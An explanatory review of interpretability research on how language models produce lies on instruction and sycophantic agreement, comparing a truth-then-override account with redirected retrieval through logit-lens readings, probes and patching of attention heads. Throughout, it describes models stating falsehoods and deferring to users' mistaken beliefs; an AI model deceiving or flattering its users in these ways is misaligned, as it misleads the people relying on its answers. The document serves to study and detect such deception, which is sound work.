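# Truth-then-override patterns inside language models that state falsehoods, and what they say about the cost of deception

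## How a language model reaches an answer, and how researchers read its layers

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. The models behind chat assistants answer easy factual questions well and also give false answers on request. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, such a model answers "Canberra", but it may answer "Sydney" if the user first tells it to lie.

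Before giving that answer, the model may have worked out "Canberra" and then replaced it with something false. Or the instruction may have steered it towards another city from the start, so that "Canberra" never came up. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers have read the model's intermediate steps. Several groups have found signs of the correct answer partway through and of the false one only later. This truth-then-override pattern resembles an old idea that human liars have to hold back the truth before they can say anything else, and it raises the question of whether a lie takes a model more computation than an honest answer.

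*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The prompt demanded a one-word answer, told the model to lie or deceive the user, and then asked for the capital of Australia. The model answered "Melbourne". But at the question mark, before the reply began, its internal state strongly favoured "Canberra". A few steps later, "Sydney" was one of several candidates, along with "Perth" and, less plausibly, "New York". Nearly all the evidence on such patterns comes from simple factual questions put to small and mid-sized open-weight models like this one, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

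### From the question to the answer

A model begins by cutting its input into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers several thousand long (8,192 in Llama-2-70B-chat, a larger Meta model from 2023). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A layer does not replace a vector. It computes two updates and adds them on:

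$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector for one token after layer $l$, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so a later layer cannot delete what an earlier one added, though it can add something that cancels or outweighs it.

The update $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. They let the words "lie" and "Australia" influence the place where the answer appears. The update $m$ comes from a block that works on each token separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), this block often retrieves stored facts.

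After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the model appends to the text before it starts again. A single forward pass therefore determines a one-word lie, or at least its first token.

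In chat models, a few template tokens separate the user's question from the reply. These are fixed formatting marks that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Each has its own vector at every layer, so the model can work on an answer at several positions after the question mark, and any reading of its internal state must specify both a layer and a token. In the Australia run, "Canberra" appeared at the question mark and "Melbourne" at the end of the template. Many other studies stay at the last token and move up through the layers. The term truth-then-override covers both cases, because the internal state favours the correct answer at one token or layer and the false answer at a later one.

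### When a false answer counts as a lie

A false answer can also come from ignorance. A model that never learned the capital of Kyrgyzstan in training may name the wrong city however clearly the user asks for the truth, and its internal states then contain no correct answer to override. For these experiments, a lie is a false output from a model that gives the correct answer when the user asks it to be truthful. This definition does not refer to beliefs or motives. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, likewise uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true from false assertions, without making any claim about intent.

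Researchers mostly elicit lies by asking the model to lie, which is called instructed lying. Models also lie without being asked, notably through sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief although it answers correctly when the user doesn't mention that belief.

Holding experiments to this definition takes some work. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied Llama-2-70B-chat on true/false questions about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They first tested every statement on the seven-billion-parameter version of the same model, with a truthful prompt, and removed any that it did not get right with a probability above 0.85. The large model should also get the remaining statements right, and it mostly did. Under one honest prompt, it was right on 99.4 percent of the scientific facts and 89.2 percent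 of the chemical elements. Under another, which differed only in the scripted words that opened the model's reply, its accuracy on elements was 64.8 percent. So even a strict filter can leave in questions that the model might answer falsely by mistake, particularly when the filter runs on a different model from the one being studied.

For some of their tests, Huan and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered wrongly with a probability under 0.1 when given an ordinary prompt and over 0.9 when prompted to lie. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain its wrong answers to these questions.

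A third method is to give a model the same statements under several prompts and compare the results. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a truthful prompt that told the model to be honest, a deceptive prompt that told it to assess each statement incorrectly, and a neutral prompt that did neither. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97 percent of the time under the truthful prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one, and by the working definition most of those wrong answers are lies. On statements joined by "or", it was right 52 percent of the time under the truthful prompt and 54 percent under the deceptive one. Both figures are about chance, so its errors there aren't evidence about lying either way. Mistral-7B still got 92 percent of the simple statements right when told to deceive, so it mostly did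 not lie.

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, is harder to classify. Its accuracy on simple statements fell from 95 percent to 49, which could mean it lied about half the time or gave the same answer to everything, since either would score about 50 percent on a two-way question. Campbell and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama-2-70B-chat, which leaned towards "False" whatever the statement was when given a lying prompt without a scripted opening to its reply. They therefore measured accuracy on true and false statements separately, and with their best prompts both figures came close to zero.

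Accuracy that far below chance cannot come from guessing. A model that gets nearly every two-choice question wrong must be using the right answer somewhere in its computation. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the model must first estimate the truth and then negate it. The scores alone do not establish that order, since a model could in principle combine the instruction and the fact in one step. Researchers have to look at the layers to find out.

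### Three tools for reading a layer

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. The researcher takes the residual stream after layer $l$ at a chosen token, applies the model's own final normalisation (a rescaling step), multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and takes the softmax:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\right)$$

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, interpret this as stopping the model early. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes the result as the choice the model would make if it had to commit at that layer. At the final layer, the formula reproduces the model's real output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports checking this match for every prompt. When an answer runs to several tokens, researchers usually score the first. Some researchers instead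 use a tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction at each layer, because middle layers may not arrange information in the way the unembedding matrix requires.

In principle, the lens shows the order in which candidate answers rise and fall through the layers. It needs no training and can be run at any token. It does not show whether later layers use the candidate it picks out.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on internal states in order to read off one property. For true and false statements it has the form

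$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h^{(l)} + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ a learned constant, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Long and colleagues trained one for each layer and each kind of prompt on 5,000 examples, and tested it on 5,000 others covering topics that it had not met in training. High accuracy means that the property is there in the layer, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up (whether the model relies on it is another matter).

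If a model under a lying prompt reverses every answer, then "the statement is true" and "the model will answer False" are the same label, and a probe trained to detect one also detects the other. High accuracy within the lying runs therefore cannot show whether the probe has found a record of the truth or a plan for the lie. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in honest runs and testing them on lying runs. Accuracy near 100 percent on the lying runs means that the attention head encodes truth in the same way in both. Accuracy near 50 percent means that the probe has found nothing that carries over. Accuracy near zero means that the code has flipped, so whatever marked a true statement in the honest runs marks a false one in the lying runs.

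Activation patching can support claims about causes because it intervenes on the model's internal states. The researcher runs the model on an honest prompt and stores those states. The researcher then runs it on the lying prompt, overwrites one part, such as the output of a few heads in a few layers, with the stored values, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the model now gives the correct answer, replacing that part was enough to change the outcome. Barez and colleagues write the effect as $s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$, where $M$ is any measure of the output, such as the gap between two logits. Campbell and colleagues patched from honest runs into lying ones and the reverse.

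Ablation is a blunter version of patching in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average, and sees what changes. Researchers use patching to test whether a component is enough to produce an answer, and ablation to test whether the model can produce the answer without it. A component may still matter even if ablating it has no effect, because other components can sometimes do the same job.

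### A worked example

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy, scores each layer by subtracting the logit of the false answer from the logit of the correct one. A positive score favours the correct answer. The table applies this score to "Canberra" and "Sydney" at four depths of a 32-layer model, using invented numbers.

| Run (invented scores, "Canberra" minus "Sydney") | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 (output) |
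|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Lie by truth-then-override | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Lie by redirected retrieval | 0.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Under softmax, a score of $d$ makes "Canberra" $e^d$ times as probable as "Sydney". At +2.0 it is about seven times as probable, and at −3.0 "Sydney" is about twenty times as probable as "Canberra". Both lies end with a score of −3.0, so nobody who sees only the output could tell them apart.

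Truth-then-override and redirected retrieval differ at layer 16. In truth-then-override, the score matches the honest run up to that layer and then turns towards the false answer. Halawi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models worked examples with wrong labels. Accuracy followed that of the honest runs until a "critical layer" and then fell. In redirected retrieval, the instruction or a user's opinion steers the search for an answer, and the score never leans towards "Canberra". *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sycophancy, finding no strong preference for the correct option at any layer once the prompt contained a user's wrong opinion.

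Patching would provide another test. Suppose a researcher copies the honest run's state at layer 24 into the truth-then-override run, and the final score rises from −3.0 to +3.5. Then $s = -3.0 - 3.5 = -6.5$, and the honest run's state at layer 24 already contained whatever separates the two answers.

Real readings are harder to interpret than these. An average over many questions can mislead. If half the questions behave like the middle row and half like the bottom one, the mean at layer 16 is +0.75, which looks like a weak form of truth-then-override on every question. The score also depends on which false answer it uses. In the run that produced "Melbourne", a score that used "Sydney" as the false answer could have stayed positive through the last layer even though the model lied. True/false and multiple-choice questions avoid that problem by fixing the possible answers in advance, which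 is one reason they are common in this work.

Researchers' readings of the layers are consistent with three explanations of what happens when a model lies. The model may work out the truth and then reverse it. The instruction to lie may instead redirect the answer before it has formed, so that there is no finished truth to reverse. Or the apparent switch from truth to falsehood may have nothing to do with lying, because a model's leading candidate answer can also change from layer to layer, or appear to when read with these tools, when the model answers honestly.

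## The view that the model works out the truth and then reverses it

If a lying model works out the truth and then reverses it, its internal states should match those of an honest model up to some layer and then diverge. Some identifiable part of the network should also do the reversing, so switching that part off, or replacing its output with the output from an honest run, should restore the correct answer. Since 2023 researchers have found evidence of both, first in models that nobody had told to lie.

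### Wrong examples in the prompt

Language models tend to continue whatever pattern their prompt sets. In 2023, Halawi and colleagues used that tendency to get wrong answers from models. Their prompts contained up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as marking sentences as positive or negative, followed by a new item for the model to classify. In the misleading prompts, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way, with all the positive sentences labeled "negative" and the negative ones "positive". The experiments covered 14 datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics, and 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters.

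GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, averaged 65.5 percent accuracy when the labels in the prompt were right and 37.4 percent when they were wrong. Confusion alone would not explain the drop, because the model was copying the error. On tasks with more than two labels, it eventually chose the specific wrong label shown in the examples twice as often as it had at the start.

The logit lens shows roughly where the copying starts. Within each model, the critical layer, where accuracy after wrong examples diverges from accuracy after right ones, was at about the same depth on almost every dataset: between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and from layer 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the answer read with the lens at layer 19 was more accurate than the model's actual output on all 14 datasets.

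The researchers switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16 to find what lowered its accuracy on misleading prompts. Switching off all the late layers raised accuracy from 37.4 to 47.7 percent. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6 percent, while switching off only the blocks that work on each token separately raised it to just 38.0 percent. This suggests that the late attention heads caused the loss of accuracy.

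Some of the late heads copy wrong labels from the prompt. In a toy task, the prompt gave "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" the label "sport". When the model had to classify "beet", these heads attended to the labels of the earlier vegetables and raised the score of "sport". Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads. Using only the toy task, they picked the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1 percent of its heads, and set their output to zero. Over the 14 real datasets, this narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by 38.9 percent on average, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were right. Zeroing five random heads barely helped.

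These figures support only a partial override. Stopping GPT-J at layer 16 recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels, so on many items the middle layers did not favour the correct answer either. Halawi and colleagues also found that models tend to lose good answers in the late layers even when every example is right. However, the middle layers do seem to respond to the meaning of the labels. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, reading the answer early no longer beat guessing. Even so, this may not be lying, since a prompt full of wrong labels could just as well teach a model that the task uses the words in an unusual way.

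### A truth signal that changes sign

Later in 2023, Campbell and colleagues used linear probes and activation patching to study Llama-2-70B-chat under explicit instructions to lie. Their work is still the most detailed case for a reversal in a model of that size.

Researchers trained probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs, where the truth of a statement and the model's coming answer no longer agree. Up to about layer 23 of the model's 80, many probes still worked, some with about 90 percent accuracy. After that, many fell to as little as 10 percent. They also trained separate probes on the lying runs and compared the learned weights. Before this drop, the honest and lying probes pointed in nearly the same direction, and afterwards they pointed in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that the model estimates whether the statement is true and then negates its estimate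 at around layers 19 to 23.

That is only a quarter of the way through the network. The same researchers measured how much each layer's attention adds directly to the gap between the scores of "True" and "False". Layers before 40 add almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 add most of it. Any reversal is therefore over long before the model starts to write its answer. In GPT-J, by contrast, the correct label itself scored highest among the candidates in the middle layers. The early evidence in Llama-2-70B is a signal about the statement, and decoding that layer as if it were the last would not give a reply.

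Patching gave causal evidence at the same depth. The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy on scientific facts from 2 percent to 63 percent. They then left each of the 320 heads in those layers out of the patch in turn to see whether accuracy dropped on 50 test statements. Only 46 heads mattered, 0.9 percent of the model's heads. Patching those 46 alone raised accuracy to 83 percent, more than patching all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads work against the correct answer.

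The search that found the 46 heads used one pair of prompts and one topic, and patching these heads worked unevenly on other prompts. When the prompt told the model to answer "in a lying manner", patching brought accuracy to within five points of the honest run on all six topics. When the prompt asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner" and the reply had a different scripted opening, patching brought accuracy on scientific facts to only 44 percent, compared with 96 percent in the honest run. The reverse patch, from lying runs into honest ones, cut accuracy on scientific facts from 96 percent to about 20 in one case. But when the lying states came from a prompt that asked for deceptive answers, it left accuracy on facts about companies almost unchanged, at 95 percent.

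A less noticed result is that the patch had to cover many tokens to work well. When the researchers patched the 46 heads at the final token only, the liar's accuracy on scientific facts rose from 4 percent to just 9. Patching the last five tokens raised it to 35 percent, the last 15 to 70, and the last 25 to 83. The probes read only the final token, so the change of sign they detect there may partly result from processing at earlier tokens. The order in which the final token's layers change therefore need not be the order in which the model settled on a lie.

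Small sets of attention heads matter in smaller models too. Huan and colleagues could reduce lying to the level of the model's ordinary errors by intervening on 12 of its 1,024 heads.

### Models trained to be wrong for one person

An instruction to lie puts words like "lie" and "incorrect" into the prompt, and those words alone might produce the patterns. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided such words by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". In one task, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They trained a separate model for each combination of 12 tasks and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters, 96 in total.

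The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer while the model's output followed Bob's rule. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, with accuracy measured as the chance that a probe ranks a true item above a false one. Transfer was less predictable in the later layers. But when the researchers trained a probe directly on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, it separated true from false items in the final layer nearly as well as was possible on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867). The process that produced the wrong answer had therefore not erased the right one, which makes sense because layers can only add to the residual stream.

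So a model can keep the truth in its middle layers without any mention of lying. One of the tasks also weakens the case for reversal. It asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob's rule was to check whether the second contained a negation word such as "not" or "never". A model can follow that rule without working out how the sentences are related. The middle layers still held the correct answer, since a probe trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 83 percent of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Finding the truth in a lying model's middle layers therefore does not establish that the model used it to produce the lie. The model may routinely compute the correct answer but reach the false one without using it.

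### Three stages and a rotation

*Interpretability of LLM Deception*, a 2024 study of 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, gives the fullest account of how the internal state changes from layer to layer. It describes three stages, which are clear in Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers gave this model each statement twice, once with a prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to lie, and compared its internal states at every layer.

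At layers 8 to 9, the honest and lying runs split into two groups. True and false statements separated only at layers 13 to 14. The truth axis for each kind of run is the arrow from the average state for false statements to the average state for true ones. At first this axis pointed the same way in honest and lying runs. From around layers 13 to 15, the lying runs' axis turned away from the honest runs' axis, passed through a right angle, and by about layer 19 pointed roughly the opposite way.

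The model thus represents the instruction before it represents whether the statement is true, so the truth signal forms in a state that already reflects the instruction to lie. This is the opposite of the order one might expect if the model worked out the truth first and the lie afterwards. The last two stages are also close together. The truth axis begins to turn at about the point where true and false statements first separate, which leaves little room for the model to finish a judgement before reversing it. The two axes do start out parallel, however, which supports the reversal view. If the instruction had simply led the model to store the statement's truth value the other way round, they would have pointed in opposite directions from the start.

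The size of the axis's rotation predicted whether a model could lie on request, which some of the smallest models could not do. The attention heads that mattered in patching experiments were in the third-stage layers. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the model towards honesty, reduced lying effectively only at layers in that stage.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, tested the rotation more strictly. They wrote 156 different instructions to lie and ran them on three models with four to eight billion parameters. For each one they computed the cosine between the honest and lying truth axes at every layer, a number that runs from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for the opposite direction. Their measure of rotation is the largest drop in that cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any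 in the second:

$$r = \max_{i \in \text{early},\; j \in \text{late}} (c_i - c_j)$$

A complete reversal gives $r = 2$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $r$ averaged 1.45 on lying prompts. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the two axes must on average have ended well over 90 degrees apart. Shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times almost never produced a value that large. When the model disobeyed and told the truth, the rotation was smaller, at 1.03, but that figure comes from only six prompts.

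The result for sycophancy is much weaker. Yang and colleagues told the model to agree with its user and then had the user assert something false. The rotation averaged 1.16, but shuffled labels gave values at least that large about 63 percent of the time. Rotations this large are apparently easy to get in this setting, so the result does not support the idea that sycophantic answers go through a reversal. A similar rotation also appeared, well above chance, when the model only had to describe a table from the other side.

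When single runs were traced through the layers, honest answers, successful lies and failed lies began close together and separated at around layer 9, which fits the early split between honest and lying runs in Llama-2-7B. Failed lies followed the same path as successful ones along the direction that separates the instruction to lie from the instruction to be honest. The model had evidently processed the instruction to lie even when it gave the correct answer, so turning the truth into a falsehood is a further step that can fail.

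### Heads that agreeing, judging and lying have in common

Pandey asked in 2026 whether lying and sycophancy depend on the same attention heads. The study compares three tasks across twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, the user names an answer, right or wrong, and asks whether it is correct. In the second task, which Pandey calls "factual lying", the model judges whether a statement is true. This isn't lying under the working definition, because nobody asks the model for a false answer and the study only compares its internal states on true and false statements. In the third task, the model is instructed to lie.

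For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between the two kinds of prompt, then counted how many top heads the tasks shared. Pandey set the cut-off at the square root of the total number of heads, so chance would give an overlap of about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy and judging statements shared 13 of their top 15 heads, and across the twelve models the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 percent. When the comparison task no longer involved correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15.

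The overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying was smaller, ranging from 25 to 74 percent across seven models and falling below half in five of them. That is still far above chance, and in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the effects of individual connections between heads were almost perfectly correlated across all three tasks. But the prompts for instructed lying make these results hard to interpret. The lying prompt called the model a dishonest assistant and told it to assert a specific wrong answer, while the honest prompt asked for a truthful answer and did not mention the wrong one. Some of the difference between the two sets of states must therefore reflect the extra words. A model could also obey the lying prompt by copying the supplied answer, without working out the truth or reversing it.

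The evidence on sycophancy is stronger because both versions of that prompt follow the same template. When Pandey set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with users' mistakes 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to the user but do not hold its knowledge, and that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway.

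These results warrant caution. In Gemma-2-2B, removing these heads increases agreement, so they normally suppress it. Whatever overrides the truth when the model does agree must be somewhere else, and this experiment does not find it. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads did the opposite, cutting sycophancy by 61 points. But that model's accuracy at judging statements was 50 percent before and after, the same as guessing, so the claim that its knowledge survived is unsupported. Even Gemma's 69 percent is not far above chance on a true/false task, which suggests that some of its agreement came from ignorance.

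The effects of further training may be the better argument. Meta's update of Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B changed only the final stage of training, and sycophancy in Pandey's test fell from 39 percent to 3.5 percent. The overlap between the top heads for sycophancy and for judging statements hardly changed, going from 57 of 72 to 51. Pandey then removed the direction in the residual stream that separates wrong user opinions from right ones, and sycophancy rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The update had therefore changed how the model responded to a user's error, but the signal for the error remained and still influenced the answer. Pandey got a similar result by training two smaller models against sycophancy. In Mistral-7B, sycophancy fell from 28 percent to 2 percent, but a probe for the user's errors still detected false statements about as well as before.

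At 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' output with its average made no clear difference to behaviour, so the findings from Gemma-2-2B may not hold for larger models.

### What the decisive heads carry

In several models, changing the output of a few heads in the early or middle layers is enough to turn many lies into correct answers, or the reverse. Lying on request does not depend on changes spread throughout the network or start only in the last layers. It is much less clear what information the heads pass on. Campbell and colleagues say the flip they found could reflect the truth of the statement, the model's "intent", or something to do with the answer tokens.

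A probe that scores near zero when a model lies may be reading a truth signal that the model has reversed, or it may have been tracking the model's upcoming answer all along. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. It examines models that answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely, some because of their instructions and some because of their training. Probes trained on the final layer of the truthful answers scored 0.056 or less, far below chance, when the model deceived nearly every time. But the truth could still be read from the middle of the network, so a reversed probe score at the final layer doesn't show that the truth signal itself was reversed. Long and colleagues infer a late reversal because the upcoming answer can already be read from the middle layers under both honest and deceptive prompts. In the deceptive runs, though, that answer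 is already the false one, so their inference needs other support.

Patching from an honest run is ambiguous because that run has processed both the statement and an instruction to be honest, and either could restore the correct answer. Taking the states from an honest run on a different statement could separate the two. Suppose the model is lying about a true statement and the honest run was about a false one. The patched model should answer "False" if the heads carry the honest run's answer, and "True" if they carry the instruction.

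The patching by Yang and colleagues comes close to this test. They took honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the output of selected heads with those heads' average output over many lying runs. If the average covers true and false statements alike, it carries no information about whether the current statement is true, but it can carry the instruction to lie. Replacing a handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, produced most of the shift towards the false answer, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The truth axis rotated along with the answer. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a reversal, because a generic signal was enough to reverse the answer in an honest run.

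Yang and colleagues say that their results do not directly show that the rotation causes the lie, and that both may have a common cause. Layers 13 to 15 are also roughly where true and false statements first separate in Llama-2-7B, which has the same number of layers as Llama-3.1-8B. If the same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction may take effect while the model is still settling on an answer, and would then be shaping the answer as much as reversing it.

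Most of these experiments used true/false questions or something like them. With only two options, a model that negates the truth and one that steers away from it give the same answer, so these questions cannot distinguish the two. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has hundreds of wrong answers, and a model that lies about it has to find one of them, which it cannot do just by negating the right answer.

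## The view that the instruction changes the answer before it is formed

On the rival view, a model that lies about the capital of Australia favors another city from the start, so "Canberra" is never the leading answer and the model has nothing to override. The best evidence for this pattern, called redirected retrieval, comes from sycophancy, where the user has already named the wrong answer. There is less evidence for it in instructed lying, and that evidence is more mixed.

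### Agreement without a preference for the truth

Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In one condition, they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before the question, always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. That rate includes questions a model gets wrong even with no opinion in the prompt, so some of the agreement reflects ignorance and doesn't count as lying under the working definition.

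To find out where the preference for the user's answer arises, they read two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer by layer. At each layer the logit lens gives a logit for each of the four letters, and the decision score of an option $x$ places its logit on a scale from the lowest of the four to the highest:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{lowest}}}{l_{\text{highest}} - l_{\text{lowest}}}$$

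If the logits for A to D were 2, 5, 3 and 1, the scores would be 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. The highest logit always scores 1 and the lowest 0, however close together they are, so a high score on one question is little evidence of a strong preference. Averages over many questions are more useful, because an option that leads only by chance in the early layers will average somewhere in the middle.

In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead in runs without a user opinion, while the user's answer pulled ahead in runs with one. The user's answer had a clear lead by about layer 19 (layer 22 in Qwen). Wang and colleagues report that in the opinion runs the model never formed a strong preference for the correct option at any layer, although the title of their study, *When Truth Is Overridden*,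 suggests that it had settled on the right answer and then lost it. They conclude that the opinion prevents the model from forming a preference for the fact.

Their causal test adds little to this. They copied states between runs at the layer where the two conditions differed most, which in Llama was layer 32, the last one. Copying in the state from an opinion-free run reduced agreement, but the answer has already formed by layer 32, so the result cannot show where the preference came from.

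### Separating the opinion from the answer

A logit lens can miss an answer that a layer represents in a form the unembedding matrix doesn't decode. A stronger test would show whether the model has the correct answer at all when it reads the opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, came close to this with a control that changes the model's answer without misleading it.

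The experiment used three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still chose the right text after they moved it to a different letter, which excludes cases where the model had only memorised the letter. On 32.8 percent of the questions that passed, at least one of the three wrong opinions a user could state made Llama switch to a wrong answer. These errors fit the working definition of a lie.

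Each remaining question appeared in three versions. In their example the correct answer is helium, and the user believes it is hydrogen.

| Version | Label of "helium" | User's stated opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | none | D (correct) |
| With opinion | D | B, hydrogen | B (wrong) |
| Labels swapped | B | none | B (correct) |

The answer changes from D to B in both altered versions. In the label-swapped version, it changes because the model still chooses helium, which is now labeled B. Anything the label swap changes inside the model must therefore be part of the normal process of finding an answer, and anything that only the opinion changes must be related to the opinion.

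Chen and colleagues copied the state of the final token from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards D. With $\Delta$ as the logit of D minus the logit of B, the measure is

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where "target" is the run that receives the copied state. If D leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 4 in the opinion run, a patch that brings the two letters level scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

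In the label-swapped run of Llama, patching did almost nothing up to layer 16 and took effect abruptly at layer 17, so before layer 17 the final token gives later layers no information about which letter is correct. In the opinion run, patching began to work at around layer 12, so something about the opinion had reached the final token several layers before the model looked up any answer there. This is the best evidence for redirected retrieval in sycophancy, because at layer 12 the final token has no correct answer that the opinion could overturn. The logit lens results are consistent with this. All four letters stayed near 25 percent until layer 16, and then the correct letter rose in the plain run and the user's letter rose in the opinion run.

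The same patching on single attention heads found two groups. Before layer 17, some heads had a strong effect in the opinion run, and Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. A head's effect in that run was only weakly correlated with its effect in the label-swapped run (0.26). After layer 16, the correlation between the two runs was 0.85. These late heads retrieve the answer. Linear probes on their output found the correct answer in plain runs and the user's answer in opinion runs, so the false answer passes through the same heads as the true one.

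On questions picked because the model agreed, replacing the output of four opinion heads in Llama with their output from the plain run cut the rate of agreement from 100 percent to 13.5 percent. The opinion is spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing the output of ten heads cut the rate to 18.6 and 23.0 percent, respectively.

The opinion heads seem to pass on a pointer, something like "the option the user named". When Chen and colleagues moved a retrieval head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became much more probable. Moving an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, which makes sense if the output is a pointer that refers to nothing in another prompt. Largely the same heads played this role when the user described the answer without naming it ("the lightest and most abundant element"), and when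 the question had no options. These heads also exist in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained as a chat assistant. In the chat version, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base version, while the retrieval heads had hardly changed.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, reached a similar account by studying persuasion. They placed a persuasive passage for a wrong option between the instructions and the answer choices, and studied cases where it changed the answer. In each of four model families, a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change. In their Llama-3 model, the strongest was in layer 17. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and earlier heads that respond to key words in the passage change which option that is. Restoring only the copying heads' attention patterns,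 not the content they copied, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 points, compared with 47.3 for restoring their whole output. The passage thus changes the answer mostly by changing which option these heads attend to. This setting differs from lying, since a model given a good argument for a wrong answer may simply be misled.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also make a model abandon a correct answer without suggesting an alternative. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model first answered correctly, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6 percent of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7 percent and Gemma on 0.8 percent. Gemma's changes left only 12 usable examples, too few to analyze.

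The opinion heads mostly dropped out, and only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer. Several of the new heads had worked against agreement in the earlier setting but now promoted the change of answer. Probes showed that these heads carried the original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it so that another can replace it. This is much closer to truth-then-override, and it occurs in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that redirects its retrieval when the user names an answer.

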